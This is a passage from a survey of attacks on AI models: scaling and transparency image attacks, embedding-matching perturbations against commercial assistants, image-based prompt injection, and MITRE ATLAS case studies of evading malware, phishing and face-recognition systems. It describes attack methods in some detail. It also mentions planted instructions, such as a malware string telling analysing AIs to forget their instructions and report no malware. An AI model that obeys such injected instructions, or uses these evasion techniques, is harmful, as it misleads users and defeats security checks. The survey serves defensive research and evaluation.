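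These were selected demonstrations without a success rate. Noever and McKee also argued that a fix would require retraining models or changing their design. That seems too pessimistic, since the hidden picture reaches the model only because the loader ignores alpha. Their later article, *Exploiting Alpha Transparency in Images to Manipulate AI Recommender Systems* (2025), suggests blending the transparency away before the image reaches the model.

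Yi, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *Can You Trust What You See?*, extended the attack to video. Some formats, such as WebM, can store alpha, but MP4 discards it. Most of the video players they checked used black or grey backgrounds, so they designed their attack differently from Xia and Chen's. Their attack succeeded every time on five object detectors, a vision-language model and Gemini 2.0 Flash, though the same caveat about perfect scores applies.

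### How these attacks differ from perturbations

Scaling and transparency attacks change which picture the model receives, whereas an ordinary perturbation exploits how the model responds to a picture. A perturbation budget such as 8/255 therefore doesn't describe these attacks, and adversarial training offers little protection against them. *On the Detection of Image-Scaling Attacks in Machine Learning* (2023) notes that scaling attacks would work even on a network that resisted all adversarial perturbations.

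| | Ordinary perturbation | Scaling attack | Transparency attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| What the attacker needs | The model, its answers or a good surrogate | The scaling method and final size | A loader that discards alpha, and a likely background colour |
| What the model receives | Nearly the same picture | A different picture | A different picture |
| When one file works on many models | When the models share weaknesses | When their software shrinks images in the same way | When their loaders discard alpha |
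| What can stop it | Usually a more robust model | Different scaling code | Different loading code |

An attack is much easier to reuse on other systems when it exploits code they share. Ordinary perturbations often fail on another model, as most did with the deepfake detectors, but one suitable PNG could mislead nearly every system in Xia and Chen's study. Relying on shared code also makes these attacks fragile, because a developer can stop a transparency attack with a small change to the loader, without modifying the model.

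### Giving people and models the same picture

The most reliable approach is to make one finished copy of each image, show that copy to people and send it to the model.

The software should first flatten the transparency by blending the picture with a solid background and removing alpha. Deleting alpha without blending would keep the attacker's hidden picture. If the background colour differs from the viewer's, the model may still receive a different picture from the one people see, and an attacker can use this difference to target services that add their own background. Showing people the flattened copy prevents this mismatch. To detect attacks as well, an operator can compare the image without alpha to versions blended with different backgrounds. Xia and Chen's detector used this comparison and correctly classified 1,000 ordinary and 1,000 attack images.

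If the picture is still too large, area scaling or another method that uses every pixel prevents attacks that rely on the scaler sampling only a few pixels. The median filter is an alternative for systems that can't change their scaler. Neither is a proven defence against text hidden in broad patterns. Zhao and colleagues built ScaleGuard to defend against such text by checking whether an image's content stays consistent at different sizes. It cut the attack's success rate from 61.4% to 24.3%, and from 42.5% to 15.0% when the attacker had one round to adapt. It rejected none of the matched harmless images in their test.

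Limiting the dimensions of input pictures reduces the need to shrink them and leaves an attacker fewer ignored pixels to use. The limit has to suit the model's input size, because a 2,000-pixel picture will still be shrunk unless the model can take it at that size. Rejecting every picture of the wrong size would be safer, but Xiao and colleagues point out that this is impractical for services whose users upload images of many sizes.

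A preview lets a user catch some of what these measures miss, provided it shows the exact image the model receives. A preview page that shrinks the image again can bring back the mismatch. Xiao and colleagues found that scaling by web browsers could also reveal a hidden picture. Many automated systems have nobody to look at a preview, so they need the same limits on the model's actions that are used for text from metadata.

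## Tests on deployed assistants that read images

Scaling and transparency attacks swap the picture before the model receives it. An ordinary perturbation can have much the same effect on a commercial assistant, even when the loading software works properly. *Laundering AI Authority with Adversarial Examples* (Zhang, Peetathawatchai and colleagues, May 2026) showed this on six companies' vision-language models, including GPT, Claude, Gemini and Grok.

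### An honest answer about the wrong picture

In Zhang and colleagues' threat model, the user sees one picture and the assistant answers as if it had received another. Suppose someone posts a perturbed photo of a drug that causes birth defects, and a reader asks an assistant whether the drug is safe in pregnancy. If the perturbation makes the assistant recognise a prenatal supplement instead, the assistant says yes, which would be correct for the supplement. The researchers call this "authority laundering", because people may believe the attacker's falsehood when it comes from a trusted assistant.

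This differs from a jailbreak or a prompt injection because the model follows its rules and is wrong only about what the picture shows. Training it to refuse harmful requests therefore doesn't help.

To find the limits of such attacks, the researchers imagined an attacker who could show the user any picture and the assistant any other. Even this attacker couldn't get an assistant with access to the news to answer "who died today?" with the name of a living person. But an attacker who also controls the question can still mislead the user. In one demonstration, people saw a headline about a billionaire's death, the perturbation imitated a photograph of Elon Musk, and the question asked only who it was. Grok named Musk. It never said that anyone had died, but a reader would conclude from the headline and the answer that Musk had.

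### Matching embeddings

The attacker in these tests doesn't know the assistant's parameters or design and uses public CLIP models as surrogates. CLIP gives images and text embeddings in the same space, so the attacker can aim for either a picture or a phrase. The attack looks for an altered image x′ that solves

max over x′ of the sum over f of cos(f(x′), f(target)), with ‖x′ − x‖∞ ≤ ε

Here x is the original image and each f is one of the CLIP encoders. Cosine similarity, written cos, is 1 when two embeddings point in the same direction and 0 when they are at right angles.

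Suppose an embedding had only two numbers, and an encoder gave (1, 0) for the original image and (0.6, 0.8) for the target. Their similarity is 0.6. If the perturbation moves the image's embedding to (0.8, 0.6), its similarity to the target rises to 0.96 and its similarity to the original falls to 0.8. The encoder now places the image closer to the target than to the original, although people still see the original picture.

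The formula contains no question or answer, so the attacker can make the image without knowing what the user will ask. Zhang and colleagues solved the problem with 15,000 steps of projected gradient descent, usually with ε = 8/255, and varied the image slightly during the search to improve transfer. They used an old method to show how little skill the attack requires.

One of their experiments hints at why the results transfer. They started from random noise and targeted the phrase "Elon Musk is smoking". The finished image contained a smoking figure that resembled Musk and fragments of the words. The perturbations seem to contain features of the target that people can also recognise, which fits the view that fragile features are partly made of familiar ones.

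### Results by model

In the first large test, the researchers altered eight photographs of well-documented events, including the Apollo 11 moon landing and the atomic bombings of Japan, to match the phrase "fake news". They asked each model five times whether each event was real, which gave 40 answers per model. GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model, graded the answers. An attack succeeded if the tested model called the event fake.

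The second test used photographs of ten public figures. The researchers altered each photograph to match each of the other nine people, which made 90 images, and asked the models who was in them.

| Model | Events called fake | Targeted identity success | Untargeted identity success |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro Image Preview | 100% | Not reported | Not reported |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | Not reported | 22.2% | 84.4% |
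| Grok 4.2 | 97.5% | 54.4% | 95.6% |
| GPT 5.4 | 67.5% | Excluded | Excluded |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 67.5% | 35.6% | 95.6% |
| Qwen 3.6 Plus | 47.5% | 48.9% | 87.8% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 37.5% | Excluded | Excluded |

The paper says that every model except Claude was wrong in most cases on the historical photographs, but Qwen was wrong in 19 of 40 answers, just under half. For seven of the eight photographs, every model called the event fake at least once.

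These results are ambiguous because the photographs really had been altered. ChatGPT answered that the moon landing image appeared "altered / synthetic". In a separate experiment, models shown a portrait beside its altered version could identify the manipulated one when asked. Some of the "fake" answers may therefore come from detecting the perturbation, not from its resemblance to the phrase "fake news". The success rates don't separate these causes. Testing perturbations of the same size aimed at a neutral phrase would have helped to do so.

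The identity test avoids this problem, since noticing noise wouldn't lead a model to name one particular wrong person. Its percentages all correspond to whole numbers out of 90, so the researchers probably counted one answer per image. The untargeted rates are less alarming than they look, because they count any failure to name the right person, which could include answers that named nobody.

The researchers excluded GPT and Claude from the identity test because both decline to identify people in images, but that policy wasn't a reliable protection. Both models refused to name the subject of a news article about a drug arrest. But when the researchers altered a screenshot of an article about a South Korean actor's death to match a photograph of Musk, both named Musk every time, even though the article's text gave the actor's name.

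Smaller demonstrations suggest how such errors could harm users. All the models recommended a $440 watch over a $50 one until the researchers altered the cheaper watch's picture to resemble a Rolex, then all switched. When the researchers altered a picture of a dangerous acne drug to resemble a prenatal supplement, five models called it safe in pregnancy in all five attempts, and only Gemini 3.1 Pro recognised the drug and gave a warning. Altered images also got past several automated content filters that had blocked the originals.

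### Where the attack struggled

Images with a lot of text were harder to disguise, probably because these models read text well. Pictures of medicine packets needed a budget of 32/255, four times the usual one. For the news articles, altering only the photograph failed against every model, so the researchers had to alter the whole screenshot, including the words. Even then, when asked what the article said, the model read the headline and identified the right person.

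A smaller budget also made the attack much weaker. At 4/255, targeted success in the identity test was close to zero for every model, though that was enough to make most models choose one smartwatch over another. At 8/255, the changes were sometimes visible, particularly in high-resolution pictures.

A long answer can reveal the attack. Grok recommended a worn-out pair of shoes over a new pair and praised the worn pair's "Air Jordan styling", which would puzzle anyone looking at the picture. An attacker who controls the question can prevent this by asking for a one-sentence answer, but an operator could have the assistant describe what it sees before it gives advice. Looking the picture up online may not help, since Google's reverse image search returned results about Musk for an altered photograph of Donald Trump.

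### Newer models and stronger attacks

Jia, Qin and colleagues (2026) ran a larger test of embedding matching in *Visual-Invariance-Augmented Feature Optimal Alignment for Transferable Adversarial Attacks against Closed-Source MLLMs*. They altered 1,000 photographs from a public collection, each to match a randomly chosen target photograph, with a budget of 16/255. Each commercial model described the altered image and the target in up to 25 words. GPT-4o then scored the similarity of the two descriptions from 0 to 1, and a score of at least 0.5 counted as a success.

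Their attack matches the embeddings of both the whole picture and small parts of it, and varies the brightness and colour balance during the search. The table compares it with the better of two earlier attacks, on models they tested in August 2026.

| Model | Better earlier attack | New attack |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 25.0% | 55.7% |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 29.9% | 59.6% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 32.3% | 61.4% |
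| Claude Opus 5 | 68.3% | 75.6% |
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | 71.3% | 81.2% |

The earlier attacks alone would have made the GPT models look about twice as robust as they were. The new attack still worked fairly well when the researchers cleaned the images first. In a smaller test on six earlier commercial models, JPEG compression lowered its average success rate from 85.5% to 80.3%, and a median filter lowered it to 60.5%.

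*One Attack to Fool Them All* (Nie, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) reported an average attack success rate of 77.1% on ten commercial models with a perturbation budget of 16/255. Halving the budget lowered the average on six of those models from 81.4% to 47.7%. Giving a model more time to reason didn't reliably protect it. On GPT-5.5, the success rate rose from 64% without reasoning to 70% with a lot of it. This is not very surprising, since the extra reasoning starts from the same misreading of the image.

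OpenAI has since released GPT-6. *VisualMontage* (2026) tested two GPT-6 models and Claude Sonnet 5.5 on misleading sequences of authentic images, so its results can't show whether perturbations still work on these models.

### Images that carry instructions

An attacker may want the assistant to take an action, such as adding a link to its answer, rather than misidentify an object. The image then has to act as an instruction. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2025) hid such instructions in image perturbations in *Self-interpreting Adversarial Images*, a separate study led from Cornell Tech. The model still describes the picture correctly, but with a slant the attacker has chosen. One altered chart of a falling share price led LLaVA, an open model, to describe the fall as a chance to buy.

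For each of 15 images, the Cornell-led team had ChatGPT write 100 questions and answer them in the desired style. They then searched for a perturbation that would make the model they were attacking give those answers:

min over δ of the average over i of L(model's answer to question pᵢ about x + δ, yᵢ), with ‖δ‖∞ ≤ ε

Here yᵢ is the desired answer to question pᵢ, and L is low when the model is likely to produce it. The search used 40% of the questions, and the test used the other 60%. The budget was usually 32/255.

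This search needs gradients through the whole model, including the part that writes the answer, while embedding matching uses only image encoders. With full access, it worked on three open models. On one of them, MiniGPT-4, the share of answers in Spanish rose from 0% to 80%, and the share containing an advertisement from 0% to 51%. LLaVA answered in Spanish 21% of the time when given the image and 1% when asked to in plain text.

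The team then tested other models with perturbations made on MiniGPT-4. The table gives the share of answers with the desired tone for ordinary and altered images.

| Model | Positive tone, ordinary / altered | Negative tone, ordinary / altered |
|---|---|---|
| MiniGPT-4 (the surrogate) | 18% / 44% | 16% / 33% |
| LLaVA | 13% / 47% | 3% / 12% |
| InstructBLIP | 11% / 31% | 26% / 42% |
| GPT-4o | 28% / 23% | 5% / 6% |

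The attack transferred to the open models but had no useful effect on GPT-4o, the only commercial model in this test. The team tried ten versions of each perturbation and kept the one that worked best, so these results favour the attacker. JPEG compression also undid most of the effect on MiniGPT-4, lowering the rate of positive answers from 44% to 23%, close to the 18% for ordinary images. A version with a visible patch survived compression, but a person would notice the patch.

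Embedding matching transfers much better, even with half the budget. Zhang and colleagues cite earlier work that found the same contrast, though their own experiments cover only misrecognition. They suggest that different models represent images in similar ways. A hidden instruction also depends on how a particular language model reacts to unusual values from its image encoder, and there is less reason to expect two models to react alike.

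#### Writing the instruction in the picture

An attacker can avoid the transfer problem by writing the instruction in the image, since most current models can read text in images. Nagaraja, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Image-based Prompt Injection*, added text to photographs telling the model to ignore the picture and output a fixed string. Twelve wordings of the command, written in large neon purple letters, succeeded 73% to 100% of the time, with two reaching 100%.

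Hiding the text made it less effective. The best camouflage gave all the letters one colour, slightly brighter than the average of the area behind them, and reached 64%. Blending each pixel separately into the background hid the text better but never got above 10%, because the model often couldn't read it either.

The study, published in March 2026, tested only GPT-4-turbo, which was already several generations old, though the researchers expected the method to work on other models. They also made the attack easier by sending each image without a question, so the model had no user request to follow instead of the command in the picture.

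*Repeat-After-Me* (2026) reports that earlier attacks using instructions in images were much less effective at making leading commercial models do real harm. Its own attack, which adapts the image to the target model, succeeded more than 47% of the time on GPT-5.5 and more than 82% on the open model Qwen3.6-27B, even though the user had asked for something unrelated. Images made for one commercial model also worked on others to some extent. *Devil in the Lens* (2026) tested 12 models with instructions placed in scenes and found that the attacks' success varied widely by model and task. Models that reasoned better weren't necessarily harder to mislead.

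### What outside tests can show

A successful attack proves that a particular version of a service could fail on a particular image, even if the researchers picked the image, target and question by hand, as Zhang and colleagues did. They argue that their success rates are lower bounds, because a real attacker could try many images in private and publish only one that works. That is fair for a determined attacker, but we can't tell from hand-picked examples how often the attack would work on an arbitrary picture. None of these experiments measures how often people carry out such attacks outside a laboratory.

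Small tests are also a poor basis for ranking models. The gap between Claude and Qwen on the historical photographs was four answers out of 40, and those answers concerned only eight images. The average for Jia and colleagues' attack on six commercial models fell from 85.5% on the 100 image pairs they used to choose its settings to 75.0% on the full 1,000.

Measured success rates also depend on how success is defined. *Where Can We Fool the Model's Mind?* (2026) altered a picture of a waterbird to match one of scissors, and some models' descriptions shifted towards metallic or scissor-like features. Whether that counts as a success may depend on how strict the grader is. Comparing the answer with the one given for the unaltered image removes some of the doubt. *AVERT* (2026), a defence against instructions carried in images, counts a self-interpreting image as successful only if the planted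 content appears in the answer to the altered image and not in the answer to the original.

Commercial services are also difficult to test because the company can change the model or the software around it without telling the researchers. *VisualMontage* recommends publishing the exact version, the reasoning settings and the date of each test. These details make a result easier to interpret, but nobody can repeat the test once the company has withdrawn that version. They also don't explain why results differ between versions. The attack by Jia and colleagues succeeded 69.6% of the time on GPT-5.5 and 56% to 61% on the GPT-5.6 models. OpenAI may have improved the image encoder, changed how it prepares images or added a filter, and an outsider can't tell which.

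Outsiders can see only part of how developers respond. Zhang and colleagues reported their findings to xAI, which makes Grok, on 3 February 2026 and offered to wait two months before publishing, but received no reply. *Conartist* (2026), which tested prompt injection on agents that operate a computer, found that the service running Claude Sonnet 5.5 checks new screenshots for injected instructions and returns a refusal if it suspects one. When this check stops an attack, researchers cannot tell whether the model itself would have followed the instruction. The check may also do little against embedding matching, because a picture of one watch altered to resemble another contains no instruction.

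## Case reports and surveys of practitioners

The tests on commercial assistants show what an attacker could do, not what attackers actually do. MITRE's ATLAS catalogue helps to separate the two by giving each technique a maturity label. MITRE's *Updates* (2025) defined the three labels in September of that year:

- Feasible: the technique has worked in a research or academic setting.
- Demonstrated: it has worked in a red-team exercise (an authorised mock attack) or in a demonstration on a realistic AI system.
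- Realized: a threat actor has used it in a real incident.

The table gives the labels for several techniques in the July 2026 release.

| Technique | Label |
|---|---|
| Manual modification of an input | Realized |
| White-box optimisation | Demonstrated |
| Black-box optimisation | Demonstrated |
| Transfer from a surrogate | Demonstrated |
| Indirect prompt injection, through a web page or document | Demonstrated |
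| Queries that waste computing power, such as sponge examples | Feasible |
| Phishing with deepfakes | Feasible |

MITRE has evidence of attackers editing inputs by hand, but its evidence for the mathematical methods common in the research literature comes from exercises and demonstrations. A technique needs only one incident to be labelled "Realized", so the label doesn't show that the technique is common or usually works.

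The lower labels are an even weaker guide, because they can lag behind events. MITRE marks phishing with deepfakes as merely feasible, yet its entry describes extensive criminal campaigns and links to a report of a scam that allegedly cost the engineering firm Arup $25 million. It is less clear whether the label for indirect prompt injection lags. Khodayari and colleagues found thousands of injected instructions on live web pages, but many were harmless, and their presence doesn't prove that they ever misled a model.

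The catalogue also describes 68 cases. MITRE classes 50 as exercises and 18 as incidents. Many of the incidents involve stolen passwords, exposed servers or malicious software packages. Only five involve an input made to get past a model that checks for fraud or malware.

### Exercises by researchers

In 2019, researchers at Skylight Cyber got malicious files past Cylance's AI malware detector. According to MITRE, they read the company's public talks and patent filings, then switched on detailed logging in the product, which exposed how it scored files. They found a second model that could overrule the first when a file looked trustworthy. By combining features of known good files with malware, they made a single string of text that got malicious files past the detector when added to the end of them.

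The same year, researchers at Silent Break Security evaded Proofpoint's email filter. The filter left its model's scores in the headers of the emails it processed, so the researchers sent many emails, collected the scores and trained a surrogate model on them. They used the surrogate to find which words raised or lowered a score, then used those words to write malicious emails that the real filter let through. Lowd and Meek had studied much the same attack on spam filters in 2005.

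In 2021, a team at the security company Kaspersky attacked one of the company's own malware detectors. The product extracts features from a file on the customer's computer and sends them to a model on Kaspersky's servers. The team treated the model as a black box but worked out the features by reverse-engineering the software on the customer's side. They trained a surrogate model on the detector's outputs and used the surrogate's gradients to alter malware files without removing the malicious part. Most of the altered files evaded the real detector.

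A MITRE team attacked a commercial face identification service in 2020. They opened a valid account, queried the service to learn which people it could identify, and trained a surrogate model on public data. They then optimised a patch using expectation over transformation, printed it, and got the service to misidentify a face as a person they had chosen. MITRE lists this case under white-box optimisation, but by its own definitions it was a transfer attack, because the team had full access only to their surrogate.

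In a 2020 exercise, Microsoft's AI Red Team carried out a white-box attack on an internal Azure service. The team entered the network with a valid account and copied the model and its training data. They made adversarial inputs offline, checked them against the live service and then used them in the attack. An attacker who has broken into a network may have easier ways to do damage, but the exercise shows that ordinary hacking can provide the full access to a model that many experiments assume.

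#### What access products give away

Black-box experiments usually assume that an attacker sees only a label or some scores. These products revealed more, through logs, email headers and software on the customer's computer. Some companies ship the model itself. In 2025, researchers at the company Skyld gained white-box access to image models by recovering them from the Google Photos app for Android, which stored some of them without encryption.

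Other systems reveal much less. *A No-Defense Defense Against Gradient-Based Adversarial Attacks on ML-NIDS* (2026) points out that outsiders can't normally query the systems that watch a company's network for intruders. Operators therefore have to check what their own products expose. The exercises don't show how often such attacks would fail, because researchers choose their targets and failed attempts are less likely to become case studies.

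### Incidents involving criminals

The incident closest to the research on image classifiers involved phishing pages, which imitate a company's website to steal passwords. *Real Attackers Don't Compute Gradients* (Apruzzese, Anderson and colleagues, 2022) describes pages in the logs of a commercial phishing detector whose makers had altered the logos of the companies they imitated. The most common change was to the style of the company's name (25 instances), followed by blurring the logo (23) and cropping it (20). Other pages left out the name or stretched the logo. Apruzzese and colleagues published screenshots of 100 evasive pages, and MITRE's counts of the changes add up to 147, so some pages probably combined several.

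The altered logos got past the model that looks for imitated brands, but other parts of the detector still flagged the pages. This is good evidence that attackers try to mislead image models and that simple edits can work against one. It can't show how often attackers evade the whole detector, because a page that got past every part would probably have been logged as an ordinary website.

MITRE describes a fraud against the Shanghai tax office's face recognition service that began in 2018 and collected $77 million. Two people in China bought personal details and high-resolution photographs of faces on an online black market. They used software to turn the photographs into videos with blinking eyes, then used modified phones to feed the videos to the service in place of live camera footage. After passing the check as other people, they sent invoices for a fake company through the tax system.

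In California, a man filed at least 180 false unemployment claims between October 2020 and December 2021. He obtained fake driving licences that combined stolen personal details with photographs of himself in wigs. When the identity service ID.me asked for a selfie, he wore the same wig as in the licence photograph. He received at least $3.4 million, and a court sentenced him to six years and nine months in prison for this and another fraud. The face-matching software was correct, since both pictures showed the same man. The system failed by accepting the forged licence, and a face-matching model robust to every pixel perturbation would have made the same match.

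The fourth case is ProKYC, a tool for making fake identity documents and matching deepfake selfie videos. The security company Cato Networks reported in October 2024 that criminals could buy it to open accounts, for example at cryptocurrency exchanges. The report is evidence of a market for such tools, but MITRE's summary doesn't include the number of victims. MITRE classes both deepfakes and altered data as *Evade AI Model*, so a count of "evasion" incidents may consist largely of identity fraud.

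The newest of the five cases targeted language models. In June 2025, Check Point, another security company, described a malware prototype called Skynet. Its code contained a message instructing any AI system that analysed it to forget its previous instructions and report that it had found no malware. The message didn't work on the models Check Point tested, and the malware seemed unfinished. Someone was trying the idea, but nobody has shown that this sample harmed anyone.

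None of the five accounts describes an attacker optimising a perturbation against a model. The identity frauds used pictures meant to convince people as well as software, and the phishing pages used changes anyone could make in a basic image editor.

### The dispute over realistic attackers

Researchers had questioned the point of small perturbations well before these cases entered the catalogue. Gilmer, Adams and colleagues argued in *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research* (2018) that papers on defences mostly studied abstract games with no connection to a specific security problem, and that they didn't describe precisely what a real attacker could and couldn't do.

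Gilmer and colleagues saw value in the research. In a passage quoted by Boing Boing (2019), they wrote that errors found through optimisation "are still just errors" and are worth removing if possible. They wanted researchers to present this work as a way to make models more reliable, and to develop realistic threat models for security work.

Apruzzese and colleagues drew on industry experience to argue that real attackers use simple tactics. Four of the six researchers worked at companies, including Meta and Norton. Besides the phishing pages, they analysed entries to a 2021 competition in evading phishing detectors. The researchers could not identify a real attacker who computed gradients, according to *Evasion Adversarial Attacks Remain Impractical Against ML-based Network Intrusion Detection Systems* (2023).

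This is probably because real attackers, like the spammer in Dalvi and colleagues' model, choose the method that works with the least effort. If blurring a logo works, an attacker has no reason to train a surrogate model and run thousands of optimisation steps.

In May 2026, *A No-Defense Defense Against Gradient-Based Adversarial Attacks on ML-NIDS* repeated that there was no concrete evidence of a real attacker using gradients to evade intrusion detection. It cites earlier work by Apruzzese's group for this rather than a new search of the evidence. The claim also suits the paper's argument that most defences against gradient attacks have drawbacks that outweigh the little protection they add to such systems. Its technical reasons are stronger. Attackers can't see the model's gradients, and network traffic measurements depend on one another, which limits the changes an attacker can make.

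#### What the absence of gradients implies

An attacker who doesn't compute gradients can still search for a weakness. *Evaluating the Robustness of a Production Malware Detection System* (2025) used gradients to shortlist promising changes, then tested them and kept the best. The paper accepts that real attackers might not use gradients, but suggests that they could pick changes at random and test those instead. Square Attack already works this way on image classifiers. White-box tests can therefore find weaknesses that an attacker might reach by trial and error, which makes them useful to a defender even if no criminal ever runs one.

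Attackers with enough money can also send many queries. In February 2026, Anthropic accused three Chinese AI companies of using about 24,000 accounts to send Claude about 16 million queries and training their own models on the answers. MITRE lists this as an incident. The aim was to copy Claude's abilities, not to craft adversarial inputs, but the number of queries was about six times what Ilyas and colleagues needed for the attack on a single image that took them the most queries. An operator may therefore fail to stop an attack in time even if it takes millions of queries, though few criminals have the resources of an AI company.

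#### Why invisible changes may now be worth the effort

The strongest challenge to the sceptics concerns motive. Zhang and colleagues, who attacked commercial assistants with altered images, concede that adversarial examples had mostly remained a theoretical curiosity and that simpler methods often achieve the same result. A phishing page only has to convince its victim, and someone hiding from a camera may not care whether the disguise looks odd.

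People who ask an assistant about a picture can see the picture too, and they may doubt the answer if they notice signs of tampering. An attacker therefore benefits from making the change invisible. A dishonest seller who alters a product photograph to influence a shopping assistant also wants the photograph to look ordinary if the marketplace later inspects it, which Zhang and colleagues call plausible deniability.

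This gives attackers a reason to use small perturbations, but it isn't evidence that they have done so. It does suggest that a catalogue of known incidents would be slow to reveal such attacks. Suppose each successful attack has a probability q of being noticed and made public. After n attacks, the chance that the public knows of at least one is

1 − (1 − q)ⁿ

If q is 50%, as it might be for a crude fraud that leaves money missing, five attacks are enough to raise that chance above 95%. If q is 1%, it takes about 300. Both values of q are invented, but they show why an empty record is much better evidence against conspicuous attacks than against ones that are hard to notice.

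As the sceptics say, the known incidents are mostly crude. They are a poor basis for predicting attacks on assistants, because many predate the widespread use of assistants and involve a different kind of target. But anyone who argues that invisible attacks are already common needs positive evidence, since we would also expect a lack of reports if nobody were making such attacks.

### Who reports and who answers surveys

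The catalogue depends on companies that have their own interests. In *MITRE ATLAS Grows through Collaboration with CTID and Industry*, Cunningham and Dotter (2026) thank 16 organisations for contributing to the catalogue, including Microsoft, several banks and the security companies CrowdStrike and Fortinet. The project added more than 20 case studies. Such companies see attacks that university researchers don't, but the security companies sell protection, so they benefit when a threat looks serious.

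Companies also reported all five incidents involving misleading inputs. Norton, Check Point and Cato Networks sell security products, while ID.me was investigating fraud against its own service. A company whose model has failed may prefer to say nothing, especially if customers haven't noticed. The record may therefore exaggerate threats that security products are sold to counter and miss failures that would embarrass a supplier.

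The academic literature has a different bias. In the paper on incentives for defence research, Zhang argues that researchers routinely test attacks under favourable conditions that make them look more dangerous than they are in practice. Someone who reads only research papers will therefore tend to overestimate how exposed deployed systems are.

Surveys can reach organisations that would never publish an incident. One survey helped to start the argument about gradients. Apruzzese and colleagues recall in their conference slides that a July 2022 research seminar on machine-learning security opened with Kathrin Grosse's results from an extensive survey of practitioners. The survey paper's title quotes the question "Why do so?", which suggests that at least some practitioners saw little reason to defend their models.

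Surveys have a selection problem too. *Towards more Practical Threat Models in Artificial Intelligence Security* (2023), a later study of practitioners, thanks the MLOps community, a group for people who build and run machine-learning systems. If the researchers recruited participants there, the sample probably favours people who are active in the field and willing to discuss security. People who never think about attacks on their models are less likely to volunteer, and some whose models have been attacked may not be allowed to talk about it.

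Even a representative survey would miss attacks that nobody noticed. A company could get better evidence by having people inspect a random sample of the inputs its model accepted as well as those it flagged. That would catch altered logos that fooled the whole system. To catch perturbations too small to see, the inspectors would also have to compare the model's answer with what the picture shows.
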